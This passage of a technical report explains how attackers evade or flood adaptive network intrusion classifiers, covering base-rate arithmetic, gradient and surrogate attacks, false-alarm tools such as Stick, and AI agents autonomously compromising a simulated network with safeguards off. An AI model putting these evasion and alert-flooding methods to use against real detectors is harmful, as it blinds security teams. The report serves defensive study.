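# False-alarm flooding and evasion attacks on adaptive intrusion classifiers, and the defences tried against them

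## What does an intrusion classifier decide, and why are both of its errors useful to an attacker?

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer or network for signs of attack and sends an alert when it finds them. An intrusion classifier does this with a trained model that labels network traffic as harmless or malicious, or as one of several types of attack. The alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates them.

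The model can be wrong in two ways: it can label harmless traffic malicious, which is a false alarm or false positive, or it can label malicious traffic harmless, which is a missed attack or false negative. Nobody can eliminate both errors, and in most cases reducing one increases the other, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007). Many organisations choose to miss fewer attacks and accept that they will get more false alarms, which take up more of their analysts' time.

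An attacker can use either error. Evasion means altering malicious traffic so that the classifier passes it. In a false-alarm attack, the attacker alters harmless traffic so that the classifier flags it, which hides real alerts among false ones.

### From packets to an alert

Networks carry data in packets. Some detectors classify packets one at a time, but many others classify flows. Wu (2026), in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, defines a flow as a sequence of packets with the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol. Because a stream of traffic has no natural end, Wu also cuts it into fixed-length time windows and classifies each window separately, so a long connection reaches the model in pieces.

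Software then turns each flow into features, numbers such as its duration, its packet count and the gaps between its packets. CICFlowMeter, an open-source tool from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, extracts 80 features, a set Wu describes as the de facto standard in flow-based research. A model built on these features receives no other information about the traffic, so two flows with identical features get the same label, whatever their senders intended. Both attacks exploit the difference between what traffic does and what the model can measure.

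*BARS* (Ahmad and Ahmed, 2026) describes the usual path in four stages: capture, feature extraction, selection of the more informative features, and classification, after which the alerts go to the SOC. During classification, many models output a score, for instance an estimated probability that the flow is malicious, and raise an alert if the score is above a threshold the operators have chosen. The alert typically carries only basic information about the event, so an analyst has to look up the details in the system before deciding whether it was real.

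Some products, called intrusion prevention systems, act on the score themselves by dropping the connection or blocking its sender. A false alarm in one of these systems cuts off a legitimate user, whereas in a system that only sends alerts it takes up an analyst's time. Writers on attacks often don't distinguish between these two harms.

### Signatures, profiles and learned classes

Signature matching compares traffic with a list of patterns that correspond to known threats, so it needs no trained model. The *Guide* gives the example of a signature for an e-mail attachment called "freepics.exe", which no longer matches once the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". Snort and Suricata, two well-known signature-based systems, are precise on threats they have rules for. However, *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)* (2026) notes that they miss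 new attacks because they have no rules for them, and that payload matching fails when the payload is encrypted.

Anomaly detection starts from normal behaviour instead. The system observes a network for days or weeks and builds a profile of it, for example that web activity takes up 13% of bandwidth during working hours. It then flags large departures from that profile. This can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless activity that is unusual. If a monthly maintenance job that moves large files doesn't run during the training period, it will look like an intrusion when it later runs.

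A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of normal and attack traffic. Random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, do well on the standard benchmarks when trained on flow features, but these features describe a complete flow, so the verdict arrives only after the flow has ended. Real products often combine supervised classification with other detection methods, but the attacks described below mainly target the supervised classifier.

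A supervised classifier has to label every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. It therefore divides the input space into decision regions, each containing all the inputs that get one label. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) pictures the inputs that a detector treats as normal as several separate patches, and calls their border the decision boundary. An attacker wants to know where that boundary runs in order to get a malicious input labelled as normal (evasion) or a harmless one labelled as malicious (a false-alarm attack).

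A neural network converts a flow's features into an internal numerical representation before labelling the flow. The space of these representations is called the latent space. *AI/ML for 5G and Beyond Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a detector that separates the two steps. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, produces the representation, and an XGBoost model classifies it. Latent space also has decision regions, so a harmless flow whose representation falls among those of attacks will probably be labelled an attack, even if a person comparing the packets would see no resemblance.

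Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, found such an overlap between a real attack class and harmless packets they had altered. They also argue that signature systems are much less vulnerable to this, because a signature is so narrow and exact that harmless traffic with a few small changes is still far from matching it. That seems right for small changes, but it doesn't cover someone who has read a published signature and tries to match it.

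The regions also go out of date. Training normally relies on future traffic resembling past traffic, but network traffic changes. Many operators therefore run an adaptive classifier, which they regularly update on recent traffic. An attacker who can send traffic may be able to influence the next version of the model through these updates.

Even without an attacker, a classifier can behave very differently on traffic from outside its training dataset. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) reports a random forest that performed strongly on its benchmark but raised almost no alerts in labelled experiments on a laboratory network. In a small live test, the same model flagged about 18% of flows, but that traffic was unlabelled, so the number of false alerts is unknown. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection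 Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites earlier work by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who argued that models trained on benchmark data rarely generalise to the diversity of real traffic.

### The rates, and the rarity of attacks

Every labelled flow falls into one of four groups. Write TP for malicious flows that the classifier flags, FN for malicious flows that it misses, FP for harmless flows that it flags, and TN for harmless flows that it passes. Three ratios then do most of the work:

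$$\text{true-positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The true-positive rate, also called the detection rate or recall, is the share of attacks that the classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real attacks, and it is the rate an analyst sees when reviewing alerts.

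Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day and 100 of them are malicious. A classifier with a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% catches 99 of the 100, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless flows. The analysts receive roughly 1,100 alerts, and 9% of them are real. If the false-positive rate rises to 1% and the detection rate stays the same, the classifier still catches 99 attacks but raises about 10,000 false alerts, and its precision, the share of alerts that are real, falls to 1%.

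Accuracy, the share of all flows that get the right label, is nearly useless here. The better of these two classifiers makes about 1,001 mistakes a day and is 99.9% accurate. A program that never raises an alert makes only 100 mistakes a day and is 99.99% accurate.

The reasoning goes back to Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base rate is how common intrusions are in the first place, and the fallacy is to leave it out when judging what an alarm means. If $I$ stands for an intrusion and $A$ for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

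$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

This quantity is also called precision. When $P(I)$ is tiny, $P(\neg I)$ is almost 1, so the false-positive rate $P(A \mid \neg I)$ dominates the denominator.

Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. He concluded that intrusion detection is limited more by the ability to suppress false alarms than by the ability to recognise attacks. Most of the published systems he reviewed fell well short of his target, several by a factor of ten to a thousand, though a few signature-based and experimental detectors came close.

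He acknowledged that his figures for how often intrusions occur were assumptions, and his argument holds only where attacks are rare. During a flood of junk traffic meant to knock a server offline, most flows may be malicious, which makes high precision easy to achieve. For the same reason, benchmarks with a high share of attacks can overstate a classifier's precision on a real network. A classifier with 99% detection and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half attacks, but only 1% on the network in the example above.

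More traffic means more false alerts. Ahmad and Ahmed work with 10 million harmless flows a day, at which a 1% false-positive rate produces about 100,000 false alerts. Low precision also persists in more capable models, at least in a related task. *HIDBench* (2026) tested language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on finding intrusions in the logs of individual machines. Average precision was 0.78 on one dataset and 0.07 on its later, harder counterpart. These figures don't transfer to network flows, but the results of network classifiers also vary with the dataset.

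### The operating point

Each threshold gives a classifier one detection rate and one false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the classifier up and to the right along the curve, so it catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The SOC chooses a point on this curve, called the operating point, as its trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks.

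*Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) requires the false-alarm and detection rates in any comparison to come from the same detector, decision rule and evaluation data. Otherwise, a drop in false alarms could mean either that the classifier has improved or that it is missing more attacks.

ROC curves can also make a classifier look better than it is. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, plotted one for an artificial dataset with 1 malicious item for every 100 harmless ones. The curve looked excellent, but the precision was too low for many practical uses. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends plotting precision against recall in such cases, because the false-positive rates that matter occupy only a small part of an ROC plot's axis. In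 the worked example, the difference between 1,000 and 10,000 false alerts takes up less than a hundredth of the plot's width.

The operating point may also move from where the SOC set it. Arp and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on test data can be hard to reproduce in practice because real traffic is so varied. The true operating point of a deployed classifier is therefore somewhat uncertain even without an attack, which gives an advantage to anyone trying to move it.

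### The Berkeley taxonomy

In 2006, Marco Barreno and his colleagues at Berkeley proposed a classification of attacks on learning systems that most later work still borrows from. Their running example was intrusion detection, so they used "intrusion" for an attack on a computer and "attack" for an attempt to make the learner fail.

The taxonomy sorts attacks along three axes. The first is influence. Causative attacks, now usually called poisoning, alter training through its data, while exploratory attacks target the finished model without changing its training. The second is the harm done. Integrity attacks get intrusions classified as normal, while availability attacks cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The third runs from targeted attacks, which aim at one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which seek any error of the right kind.

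The second axis separates integrity attacks from availability attacks. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. The common summary, that integrity means missed attacks and availability means false alarms, comes from *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which says availability attacks cause denial of service "usually via false positives". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), from much the same group, again included both errors in the definition, but a few lines later described an availability violation as harmless inputs wrongly filtered out. It also added privacy as a third kind of harm.

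NIST's current terms fit even less well. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) reserves "availability" for attacks that deny people timely and reliable access to a system. Forcing a model to give the prediction the attacker wants is an integrity violation, so making a classifier flag a harmless flow seems to be one, even if the purpose is to overwhelm the SOC. The names "false-alarm attack" and "evasion" avoid this confusion.

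By 2010, researchers had published availability attacks on systems that were still learning. Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok, for example, had shown that an attacker could make Autograph, a system that writes its own rules for blocking worms, learn rules that blocked legitimate traffic. Barreno and colleagues wrote in the 2010 Berkeley paper that availability attacks on the learning component of a system that had finished training were "not common". They suspected that anyone who wanted to cause a denial of service without touching the training data had easier ways to do it. That was a reasonable guess when the expected harm was blocked traffic, but it is less persuasive when the target is the attention of the people reading the alerts.

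### Sideways, downwards or both

Ahsan and Liu describe the two attacks as movements of the operating point on the ROC plot. Successful evasion moves the point straight down, because the classifier catches fewer attacks while flagging the same share of harmless traffic. A false-alarm attack moves it to the right, because the classifier flags more harmless traffic with detection unchanged. Changing the threshold moves the point along the curve, where accepting more of one error reduces the other. An attack moves it off the curve, increasing one error without reducing the other.

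Ahsan and Liu report that the literature had described only attacks disguised as harmless traffic. This is too strong, since Chung and Mok were producing false positives in a learning system two decades ago, but it is a fairer description of what researchers usually study. Ahsan and Liu argue that researchers have tended to treat "adversarial example" and "disguised attack" as the same thing, partly because harmless traffic is so plentiful in training data that they expected models to be robust on it. Even Ahmad and Ahmed, whose whole subject is reducing false alarms, still assume an adversary whose only aim is to get malicious traffic through without an alert. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) is an exception, and examines both errors together for detectors on the controller area network, the internal network of a vehicle.

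The changes below are for the example network, which has 1,000,000 flows and 100 attacks a day. The 50% detection rate after evasion is only for illustration.

| Operating point | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As chosen by the SOC | 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| Sideways | 99% | 1% | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 | 1% |
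| Downwards | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 50 | about 1,000 | 5% |
| Both | 50% | 1% | 50 | 50 | about 10,000 | 0.5% |

The attacker needs about 9,000 additional false alarms a day to cause the sideways shift, which is less than 1% of the flows on the network. The classifier is no worse than before on everyone else's traffic, so rerunning the old test set would not reveal a problem.

Evasion is even harder to detect than a flood of false alarms. Axelsson noticed that the low base rate of attacks also makes the absence of an alarm nearly always correct, however poor the detector. In the example, after evasion has hidden half of the attacks, more than 99.99% of the flows that raise no alert are still harmless, and no daily total would reveal the 50 missed attacks. The people handling the alerts can at least see a flood, although they may blame it on a badly tuned classifier.

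The two movements can also reinforce each other. The obvious remedy for a SOC facing 10,000 false alerts a day is to raise the threshold. That moves the operating point back to the left, but also down, because a higher threshold lets more real attacks pass. An attacker who can only cause false alarms may therefore also get some attacks past the classifier.

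## How can an attacker learn where the classifier draws its lines, and how realistic is that?

Evasion and false-alarm attacks solve the same problem. The attacker looks for the smallest change to an input that moves it into the other decision region, using only changes that the attacker is able to make. Let $x_0$ be the features of the original flow, $x$ its features after the change, $d(x, x_0)$ the size of the change and $f(x)$ the label that the classifier gives. Let $P(x_0)$ be the set of altered flows that the attacker can produce, and $t$ the label that the attacker wants. The problem is then

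$$\min_{x} \; d(x, x_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = t \;\text{ and }\; x \in P(x_0)$$

In evasion, $x_0$ is malicious and $t$ is "harmless", whereas in a false-alarm attack $x_0$ is harmless and $t$ is "malicious". The formula is otherwise the same, but the permitted set $P(x_0)$ usually differs because altered malicious traffic must still do its damage, a constraint that doesn't apply to harmless traffic.

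A change that only just crosses the boundary is fragile, since the operators can undo it by adjusting the threshold slightly. For this reason Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, fixed the largest change they would allow and looked for the most harmless-looking point within that distance:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x} \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}$$

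Here $g$ is the classifier's score, which is positive for inputs it labels malicious. Biggio and colleagues minimised $g$ by gradient descent. The gradient gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the method takes small steps the opposite way. If a step goes past the allowed distance, the method moves back to the limit. A false-alarm attack would maximise $g$ under the same limit.

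Gradient descent can fail because a classifier's score means little far from its training data. The search may get stuck there, or stop at a point that the attacker's estimate of the classifier wrongly marks as safe. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the search towards regions with many known harmless samples. This requires larger changes to the attack but makes success more likely. An attacker who wants false alarms could instead steer towards regions with many known attacks. The detectors in the experiments were easy to evade, but the samples were malicious PDF files, which an attacker can change more freely than network traffic.

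### A classifier with two features

Suppose a classifier reads two features, $a$ and $b$, and computes the score

$$s = 0.8a + 0.6b - 1$$

The classifier flags a flow when $s > 0$, so its boundary is the straight line $s = 0$. Because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, $|s|$ is also the flow's distance from that line.

A harmless flow at (0.5, 0.5) has a score of −0.3 and lies 0.3 from the line, while a malicious flow at (1, 1) has a score of 0.4 and lies 0.4 from it. An attacker who can change both features freely takes the shortest path, at right angles to the line. The harmless flow reaches the line at (0.74, 0.68) and the malicious one at (0.68, 0.76), and a slightly larger change moves each across. The false-alarm attack is a little easier here only because its flow starts closer to the line.

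Now suppose the attacker can only increase $b$. The harmless flow still crosses the line if $b$ rises by more than 0.5, a larger change than 0.3. The malicious flow can't cross, because every increase in $b$ raises its score and moves it further from the line. An attacker limited in this way can cause false alarms but can't evade detection.

In practice, an attacker can often add to traffic or delay it, but can't remove what the attack needs to work. Biggio and colleagues faced the same restriction with PDF files, where removing content wasn't feasible, and noted that their method can handle feature values that can only increase.

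Which attack this favours depends on the classifier. If the weight on $b$ were −0.6, increasing $b$ would lower the score, which would help evasion and hinder false alarms. In a classifier with a curved boundary, the same feature can count towards an alert in one region and against it in another. Limits on a feature's range can also prevent an attack. If $b$ couldn't exceed 1, the harmless flow in the example would stop exactly on the line, at (0.5, 1), and the classifier would not flag it.

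### What the attacker has to know

To work out these changes, the attacker needs to know that the classifier uses $a$ and $b$, how it weighs them and where it draws the line between alert and no alert. Someone who knew only that $b$ counts towards an alert could still increase $b$, but wouldn't know by how much.

Researchers usually call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, black-box if the attacker knows nothing about its internals, and grey-box if the attacker knows part. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) divide the attacker's knowledge and abilities into five "powers": access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, the ability to see how it classifies chosen inputs, and the ability to change either real traffic or the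 numbers computed from it. They assume an attacker who already controls at least one device inside the monitored network and wants to stay there unnoticed.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can work out directly where it draws its lines. Apruzzese and colleagues think attackers are unlikely to get a copy, because the detector runs on a machine that requires high privileges to access and that few other devices can contact. If the product is commercial, its code may not be readable even from that machine. They add that an attacker who controlled the detector would have more direct ways to reach their goals than making subtle changes to traffic.

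An attacker who doesn't have the model can instead query the classifier repeatedly and infer the boundary from its verdicts. Some methods need a numerical score for each input, while others need only the label. In *Security Theater*, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) tested attacks that used only accept-or-reject answers. One method searched around accepted inputs to find more that the classifier would accept, and the other used the answers to train an imitation of the classifier. On ten datasets, three of them from cybersecurity, the attacks evaded the classifiers more than 95% of the time on average, although the classifiers had seemed over 90% accurate to their defenders.

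That result depends on assumptions that favour the attacker. Sethi and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the number, range and type of the features and could send a fixed number of probes without being detected. They also counted as a success any input the classifier accepted, whereas a real intruder usually has to start from a particular attack and keep it working.

On a network, the verdicts themselves are hard to see. A detector sends its alerts to the SOC and tells the sender nothing. Apruzzese and colleagues found three situations in which an attacker could observe a verdict directly:

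- The detector automatically blocks what it flags, so the attacker can see which connections fail. The attacker has to know that such blocking is in place and that it applies to this traffic.
- The attacker gets into the detector's logs or console, which normally only its administrators can open.
- The organisation uses a commercial product, and the attacker buys the same one and experiments on it privately. The attacker then has to find out which product it is and build a network that resembles the target's.

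Probing can also expose the attacker, because each query adds unusual traffic and a burst of queries can set off other, simpler detectors. A careful attacker would therefore spread the queries over days or weeks, which takes more effort and gives someone more time to notice.

### Surrogates, transfer and indirect signals

An attacker can avoid most of this probing by training a surrogate model that imitates the target, then working out the changes on the surrogate. In the version Biggio and colleagues tested, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data, so they gather similar data, for example by recording network traffic, and train the surrogate on that. An attacker who can see the target's verdicts can also use them as labels, to make the surrogate imitate the target more closely.

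The method relies on transfer, the tendency of an altered input that fools one model to fool others trained for the same task. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, measured this on a dataset of 6.3 million flows. She used eight methods to alter malicious flows until one neural network classified them as harmless, then tested them on fifteen detectors, including that network. The three strongest methods had median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88. Two others averaged 0.53 and 0.47, and the remaining three did worse.

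The choice of target model mattered as much as the attack method. On a test set that mixed ordinary and altered attacks, the detection rate fell from 97% to 65% for a random forest, but only from 98% to 87% for LightGBM, another model built from decision trees. Alatawi gives the average success rate across all the detectors as 0.41 in the abstract and 0.56 in the results. The higher figure fits the detection rates, which fell from 87% to 67% on average in a mixed test where slightly under half of the malicious flows were altered.

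These rates are probably higher than an outsider would achieve. Alatawi trained the surrogate and the targets on the same dataset, so the attacker in effect had the defender's training data. The study also measured only evasion, and its transfer rates may not hold for harmless flows altered to trigger false alarms.

The fourth, indirect source of knowledge is the detector's effect on network performance. A busy detector may slow responses or cause packet loss, and an attacker can try to infer from these side effects how it is treating the traffic. The attacker doesn't need verdicts or a copy of the model, but does need a long stay on the network and a way to separate the detector's influence from ordinary variation in load.

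### Feature space and traffic space

Alatawi altered numbers in a table. This is an attack in feature space, where the researcher edits the values that the model reads and checks whether the label changes. A real attacker works in traffic space, which most researchers call problem space, and has to change the traffic so that the software computes different values from it. For example, Apruzzese and colleagues note that a researcher can lengthen a flow by entering a larger number for its duration, while a real attacker has to rewrite the malicious program so that its communication takes longer. To edit the numbers directly, the attacker would need control of the component that computes them.

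*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reports that most published attacks on intrusion classifiers are in feature space, and gives several reasons why their results may not hold in practice.

An attacker has little freedom to change some features. A flag is either on or off, a protocol number has to be one that exists, and the features that describe replies depend on how the other machine behaves. Other features can't be changed independently. For example, a flow can't last longer while the gaps between its packets shrink in both directions. Much of the theory of these attacks comes from work on image classifiers, which have few such restrictions because an attacker can change each pixel on its own.

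An attacker who knows which feature values would work must still find traffic that produces them, a problem known as inverse feature mapping. It may have no exact solution, and the nearest available traffic usually changes other features too. These side-effect features, as elShehaby and Matrawy call them, can help or hurt the attacker.

The two-feature classifier shows how much limits on changing traffic can matter. Let $b$ be the number of packets in a flow and $a$ their average size, each on its own scale, and suppose the attacker can only add small packets. This raises $b$ but lowers $a$. If each unit added to $b$ takes one unit off $a$, the score changes by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 per unit, so adding packets to raise a false alarm makes the flow look more harmless instead. The same change lowers the malicious flow's score, as evasion requires, but that flow would need more than two units to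 cross the line, and its average packet size would then have to be negative, which is impossible.

The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack. The receiving machine may discard a packet with false header values, and changing a packet's content can destroy the attack it carries. elShehaby and Matrawy credit three recent attacks with keeping the altered traffic harmful, but they repeat an earlier survey's complaint that researchers who alter real traffic rarely check for this. Success rates measured in feature space are therefore better evidence of a model's sensitivity than of how often an intruder would get through.

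### Which routes are practical?

elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed research on evasion published since 2022 and used it to draw an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps it requires. Some steps are alternatives, and others are all necessary at once. Their tree starts with a choice between altering features and altering packets.

The first branch fails almost immediately because an outsider has no access to the features. The second is more promising because attackers can alter their own packets. But they must keep the traffic valid and malicious, deal with side effects, and find out which features the classifier uses and how it weighs them, so they face most of the first branch's difficulties too. The paper's taxonomy groups the obstacles under three headings: what the attacker knows, where the attacker makes the changes, and whether the model keeps changing.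 The paper's retraining experiment suggests that when the model does keep changing, an attacker's knowledge goes out of date quickly.

They are sceptical of many attacks that other researchers call black-box. Some of these assume that the attacker knows the classifier's features and how it processes them, which they think is too much knowledge for a black-box attack. Others give the attacker enough control over the detector to collect its verdicts. Someone with that much control, they argue, could use trial and error to find a change that evades detection, and the organisation's problem would no longer be a machine learning problem.

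Three routes remain open in the tree:

| Route | What it requires | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Blind changes | Control of some traffic, with no knowledge of the model and no feedback | The effect varies between models, and a change can make an attack easier to detect |
| Indirect signals | A long presence on the network and the ability to measure its behaviour | The signals also vary with load and hardware, and the long stay raises the risk of discovery |
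| A surrogate model | Recent data similar to the target's training data | The data are hard to get, and changes that fool the surrogate may not fool the target |

For the surrogate route, elShehaby and Matrawy examined an attack by Islam Debicha and colleagues on detectors of botnets, which are networks of infected machines. The attackers worked on real traffic and never queried the target, but they had half of the target's training dataset. elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that anyone could collect so much labelled data by listening to a network, but they still think all three routes could do serious damage.

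Apruzzese and colleagues were less reassuring in 2021. They ranked as most realistic the attacks in which the attacker alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no training data. An attacker of average skill could carry these out with few resources. The two papers agree that such attacks are possible and differ mainly on how much an outsider can guess. Apruzzese and colleagues expect an expert to guess some of the features, because different detectors use similar ones. elShehaby and Matrawy answer that nobody can be sure the guess is right, and that defenders can choose features that are hard to alter. The guess is probably good for the many research models that use CICFlowMeter's 80 features, but there is less reason to trust it for a commercial product whose features are secret.

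Neither paper covers false alarms in much depth, but several of the obstacles are weaker for an attacker trying to cause them. This attacker doesn't have to preserve any malicious function, which removes one of the hardest requirements in the tree. An alert during probing is a partial success rather than the setback it would be in an evasion attack, at least until the SOC traces it to its source. If the detector also blocks traffic, the attacker can see a harmless connection fail and has little to lose by trying.

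Reliability also matters less to a false-alarm attacker, who can make up for a low success rate by sending more flows, than to an intruder, who needs particular malicious flows to get through. In the example network from the previous section, the attacker needed about 9,000 extra false alarms a day. If only one altered flow in ten raised an alert, that would take 90,000 flows, or 9% of the day's traffic. Someone who controls several machines could send that many, but they would be easier to notice. The tree's pessimistic results on evasion therefore apply only partly to false-alarm attacks, which Ahsan and Liu's industrial study tests more directly.

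### Do AI agents make it easier?

Many of these judgements depend on how much money and effort an attack takes. In 2021, when people had to do the work, Apruzzese and colleagues thought that only skilled and highly motivated attackers could feasibly buy the product the target uses and rebuild the target's network.

AI agents can now do much of the work of finding a classifier's boundary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median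 GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, and an attacker would need the same abilities to work out a classifier's boundary from indirect signals.

However, the network had no active defenders. Its machines ran automated protection, but Help Net Security notes that the network had no security operations centre and that neither people nor AI responded to incidents. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the results are not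 evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

The institute's earlier tests were even easier. In April 2026, and again in July, AISI warned that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that the tests did not penalise models for actions that would trigger alerts. A model in those tests had no reason to avoid detection, so its success is weak evidence that it could probe a classifier unnoticed. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, included evasion among its 22 short tasks. The model solved 20 of them at least once, but that total also covers network attacks and finding software flaws.

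Evidence from real attacks also points to lower costs. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lack, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than it changes their goals.

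An agent's speed and persistence help with some of the obstacles above more than others. An agent can train many surrogates, set up a copy of a commercial product, or spread its probes over weeks, so attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues reserved for the highly motivated are probably within reach of more people now. But speed and persistence don't give an outsider the target's training data or reveal alerts that only the SOC receives. An agent that first broke into the detector or its data store could get both, but it would then have little need to fool the classifier.

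## Can harmless traffic be made to look malicious?

Signature detectors are the simplest to fool with harmless traffic because anyone who can read their rules knows what sets them off. In 2001, *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, by Patton, Yurcik and Doss, described a tool that wrote packets to match the rules of Snort. It reproduced almost 100% of the signatures in the rule files they tested, enough to set off several hundred different alarms. The packets contained the patterns in the rules but carried no attack. The researchers called this "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo, and kept the tool private.

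They listed five ways in which an attacker could use it:

- To mask a real attack, the attacker sends many false alarms with varying sources and patterns at the same time.
- To misdirect an investigation, the attacker forges the source address, so that one organisation appears to be attacking another.
- To discredit evidence, the attacker plants false alarms in the logs, after which nobody can rely on the logs as proof.
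- To condition analysts, the attacker repeats a harmless activity until they mark it as a false positive, and then uses the same activity in a real attack.
- To skew statistics, the attacker feeds misleading traffic to an anomaly detector that is still learning what is normal.

False alarms can lead to missed attacks through conditioning. Skewing statistics is a form of poisoning. The experiment covered only the alarms, so the five uses were predictions about what attackers would do with them.

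At the time, Snort judged each packet on its own, which was fast but ignored context. A TCP connection, the kind that carries most web and e-mail traffic, begins with an exchange of three packets, so a detector that tracks connections can ignore a packet that doesn't belong to one. Patton and colleagues considered this the stronger of their two remedies. The other was to vary the matching method at random, so that an attacker who knew a rule could no longer be sure of triggering an alarm. They admitted that some signatures allow only one method, and that attackers would adapt.

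A program called Stick automated the flood of false alarms. Its author, Giovanni, wrote in *Fun with Packets* that it targeted the people who handle alerts, not the network itself. According to Patton and colleagues, it could produce 450 alarms from random addresses within two seconds. The FBI warned about Stick in March 2001, before its release (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008, *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*). That month Stick's author, posting to a mailing list as Cortez, wrote that only makers of intrusion detection systems would receive it for the time being (Cortez, 2001, *Re: Stick DOS*). One commercial sensor had switched itself off during testing.

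Giovanni also wanted detectors to check the state of a connection before raising an alarm, and Snort added TCP tracking in version 1.8. To set off an alarm, an outsider then had to send several packets and find a machine inside the network that would answer. Tedesco and Aickelin point out that connection tracking can't cover attacks that consist of a single packet or protocols that have no connections. Tracking also does little against an attacker who controls a machine inside the network and can open real connections from it.

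### An early test on a learned detector

A trained classifier has no list of rules that an attacker can copy. Patton and colleagues suspected that anomaly detectors had the same weakness as Snort but didn't test any. In *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (2019), Clements, Yang and colleagues later attacked Kitsune, an anomaly detector that raises an alarm when its small autoencoders reconstruct traffic poorly.

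In one experiment, Clements and colleagues started from 1,000 harmless samples, and each of their four methods changed the label every time. The method that changed the fewest features altered an average of 1.21 out of about 100. However, they call these "integrity" attacks, which they define as hiding malicious traffic, so either the name or the description of the samples is wrong. If the description is right, this was an early false-alarm attack on a learned detector. The experiment altered only feature values, and they left producing real traffic for later work.

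### Padded messages from an industrial sensor

Ahsan and Liu sent real traffic in an industrial network where sensors report readings over MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. Each sensor publishes its readings to a server, which forwards them to subscribed machines. The classifier runs in the security operations centre (SOC) on packets captured from the network.

The attacker must already control at least one device on this network. The device is authorised to send messages, so the firewalls let its traffic through and the server accepts it. The attacker doesn't know the classifier's design, its training data or the features it uses, and never sees its verdicts. This is the route of blind changes in elShehaby and Matrawy's attack tree. The classifier has finished its training and doesn't update during the attack.

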